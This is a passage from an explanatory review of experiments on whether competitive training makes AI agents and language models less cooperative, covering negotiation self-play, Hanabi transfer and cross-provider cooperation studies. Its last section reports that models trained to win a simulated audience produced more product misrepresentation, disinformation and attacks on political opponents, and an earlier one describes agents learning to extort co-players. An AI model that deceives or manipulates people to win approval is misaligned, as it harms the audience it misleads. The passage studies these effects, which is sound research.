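Baker later also tried negative weights and reported, without giving figures, that they made agents learn to track one another's reputations much more reliably. This result suggests that rewarding harm in some training games can help agents tell friends from enemies, as long as they also train in games that reward cooperation. OpenAI Five's reward always penalised it for the other team's gains.

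### Selfish agents with new partners

*Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) describes uncooperative behaviour that persisted with new partners. Social value orientation is how an agent weighs its own reward against other agents' rewards, much as team spirit does within a team. The researchers trained new agents to do as well as possible alongside existing ones, then gave them unfamiliar partners. Agents that had trained with selfish partners kept defecting no matter how cooperative the new partners were.

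This is carry-over from one set of partners to another, but it needn't involve a wish to harm them, because an agent gets more reward by exploiting an unconditional cooperator than by cooperating with it. The missing Dota test would avoid this ambiguity, since attacking would either gain the attacker nothing or reduce its reward.

Further training can also make selfish agents cooperative, as Willis and colleagues did by increasing reward sharing. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), agents became cooperative without reward sharing. Some agents first learned to adapt to varied opponents during a game. Others then trained against these adaptable agents and learned to extort them into accepting a worse deal. When two extortionists trained against each other, they pushed each other to cooperate more.

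Agents learned to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma when they trained against a mixture of learning agents and simple fixed strategies, but ended up defecting when they trained only against another learning agent. OpenAI Five had some variety in its opponents because it played past versions of itself, but they were all trying to win the same zero-sum game. These experiments also show only what agents can learn with more training, and an agent deployed without it might keep its old behavior.

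### Language models trained on competitive games

Language models make carry-over easier to study, because the same model can play a game, solve a maths problem and work with a partner. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models through self-play on three zero-sum games: noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. The average score of one model with 4 billion parameters on eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, although it had not trained on any benchmark problems. Habits such as working through a problem case by case carried over from the games to mathematics.

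A model can carry over skills from competitive training without having any desire to beat people. Liu and colleagues tested whether skills carried over to reasoning and other competitive games, but left training on cooperative games to future work.

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, did test cooperation. They trained another model of the same size on noughts and crosses, the simple poker game and a small version of Hanabi, a card game in which players give one another hints and share a score. Some versions trained on one game, others on several. Yuan and colleagues then had them play Hanabi and work on maths and science questions through AutoGen, a system in which several copies of a model cooperate. Higher numbers are better in both columns:

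| Training games | Small Hanabi | AutoGen average |
|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | 50.48 | 80.15 |
| Poker | 44.98 | 81.54 |
| Noughts and crosses, and poker | 24.48 | 80.34 |
| Hanabi | 55.55 | 81.54 |
| All three | 54.33 | 82.15 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that models need cooperative games to develop skills that transfer to cooperative work. They point to the model trained on both competitive games, which did poorly at Hanabi and scored 1.8 points lower on AutoGen than the model trained on all three games. But about half of the AutoGen gap comes from two questions in a 30-question maths contest. The model scored 79.14 on AutoGen before any of this training, so competitive training didn't make it worse at working with copies of itself. The poker-trained and Hanabi-trained models got the same AutoGen score.

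The Hanabi results are also inconsistent. Training on either competitive game alone led to a much better score than training on both, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition steadily erodes cooperation. And a low Hanabi score shows a lack of skill, since a player that hurts its partner also lowers its own score.

An excerpt from one model's reasoning shows how a competitive role can carry over. After training on noughts and crosses, the model wrote that it was the second player and should block its opponent. In a debate about a maths problem, it wrote that it was on the negative side and should find another answer to convince the judge. The instructions had assigned it the negative side, so the example fits the view that competitive behaviour returns when something prompts it.

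In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) used a reward much closer to OpenAI's. Two copies of GPT-3.5 negotiated over books, hats and balls that each copy valued differently. Each copy's reward was *X* + λ*Y*, where *X* was the value of its own items and *Y* the value of the other's. They trained models with λ at −1, 0 and +1. In each of up to ten rounds, they ran 500 games and reinforced the more successful dialogues.

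With λ at 0, the average reward rose from 0.4 to 5.8 in self-play and from 0.8 to 4.9 against humans. With λ at +1, it rose from 0.7 to 12.1 in self-play and from 4.6 to 11.6 with humans. With λ at −1, the strictly competitive setting, the models got better at reaching deals with themselves but didn't improve against GPT-4 in 100 games per round. In preliminary tests, they also routinely failed to reach agreements with humans.

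Those failures are weak evidence of hostility. At λ = −1, a player that expects the worse half of a bargain does better by refusing, because a failed deal gives both players zero. The models also seem to have become too used to negotiating with themselves. A better test would be to train a model at −1 and then tell it that it was playing at +1. If it still refused deals that were good for both players, and a model trained at 0 accepted them, competitive training would be a plausible cause.

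Competitive skill and willingness to cooperate can also vary separately. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation across providers and generations* (2026) reports that models from different companies have become more alike in how rationally they compete but less alike in how much they cooperate. Anthropic's leading models mostly cooperated even in the final round of a repeated game, where people typically cooperate only 10% to 20% of the time. GPT-5 Mini defected 33 times as often as GPT-4o Mini. The researchers attribute the differences mainly to how each company trains its models to behave well, though they compared finished models and did not change one part of the training at a time.

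*Coopshift* (2026) compares models trained on example answers with versions that then had further alignment training. In three of the games tested, the further training made models more cooperative in one-off decisions but less cooperative in repeated play. In some games, the direction of the effect also varied between model families. Results from a single game could therefore be misleading. To find out what competitive training does, researchers would need to test several models on several games and compare each model with a copy that had no competitive training.

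### Competing for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found that competition can make language models behave worse in ways their developers didn't intend. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two competing messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. Training reinforced the message most of them preferred. In one version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

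El and Zou then used GPT-4o to look for harmful content in messages about new products, candidates and stories. Across five kinds of harm and two models, harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations. The table gives the percentage of messages with each problem before training and after the version that included the audience's comments:

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
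|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populist election rhetoric | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Election disinformation | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Social media disinformation | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

Most of these problems are forms of dishonesty that harm the audience rather than the competitor. A model could beat its rival but had no way to sabotage it. Populist rhetoric comes closest to hostility towards opponents. In one example, a candidate at first described only as a defender of the Constitution was later described as fighting an assault on it by the "radical progressive left". The models had learned to write this way because it won votes from the simulated audience, so they attacked political opponents as a means of winning.

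The new messages also came from the same three tasks as the training messages. El and Zou's results show harmful behaviour developing during a competition, but they don't show that it continues after the competition ends. Their models had no teammates or shared reward. Like OpenAI Five, though, they were under pressure to do better than an opponent, which in both cases rewarded some behaviour that the developers didn't want.

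None of these language-model experiments trained teams against each other and then gave them a chance to cooperate with each other. A close equivalent of OpenAI Five would have to do both, sharing reward within each team and penalizing each team for the other's gains. It would also have to count attacks on former opponents that gave the attacker no advantage, separately from lies, mistakes and failures to coordinate.
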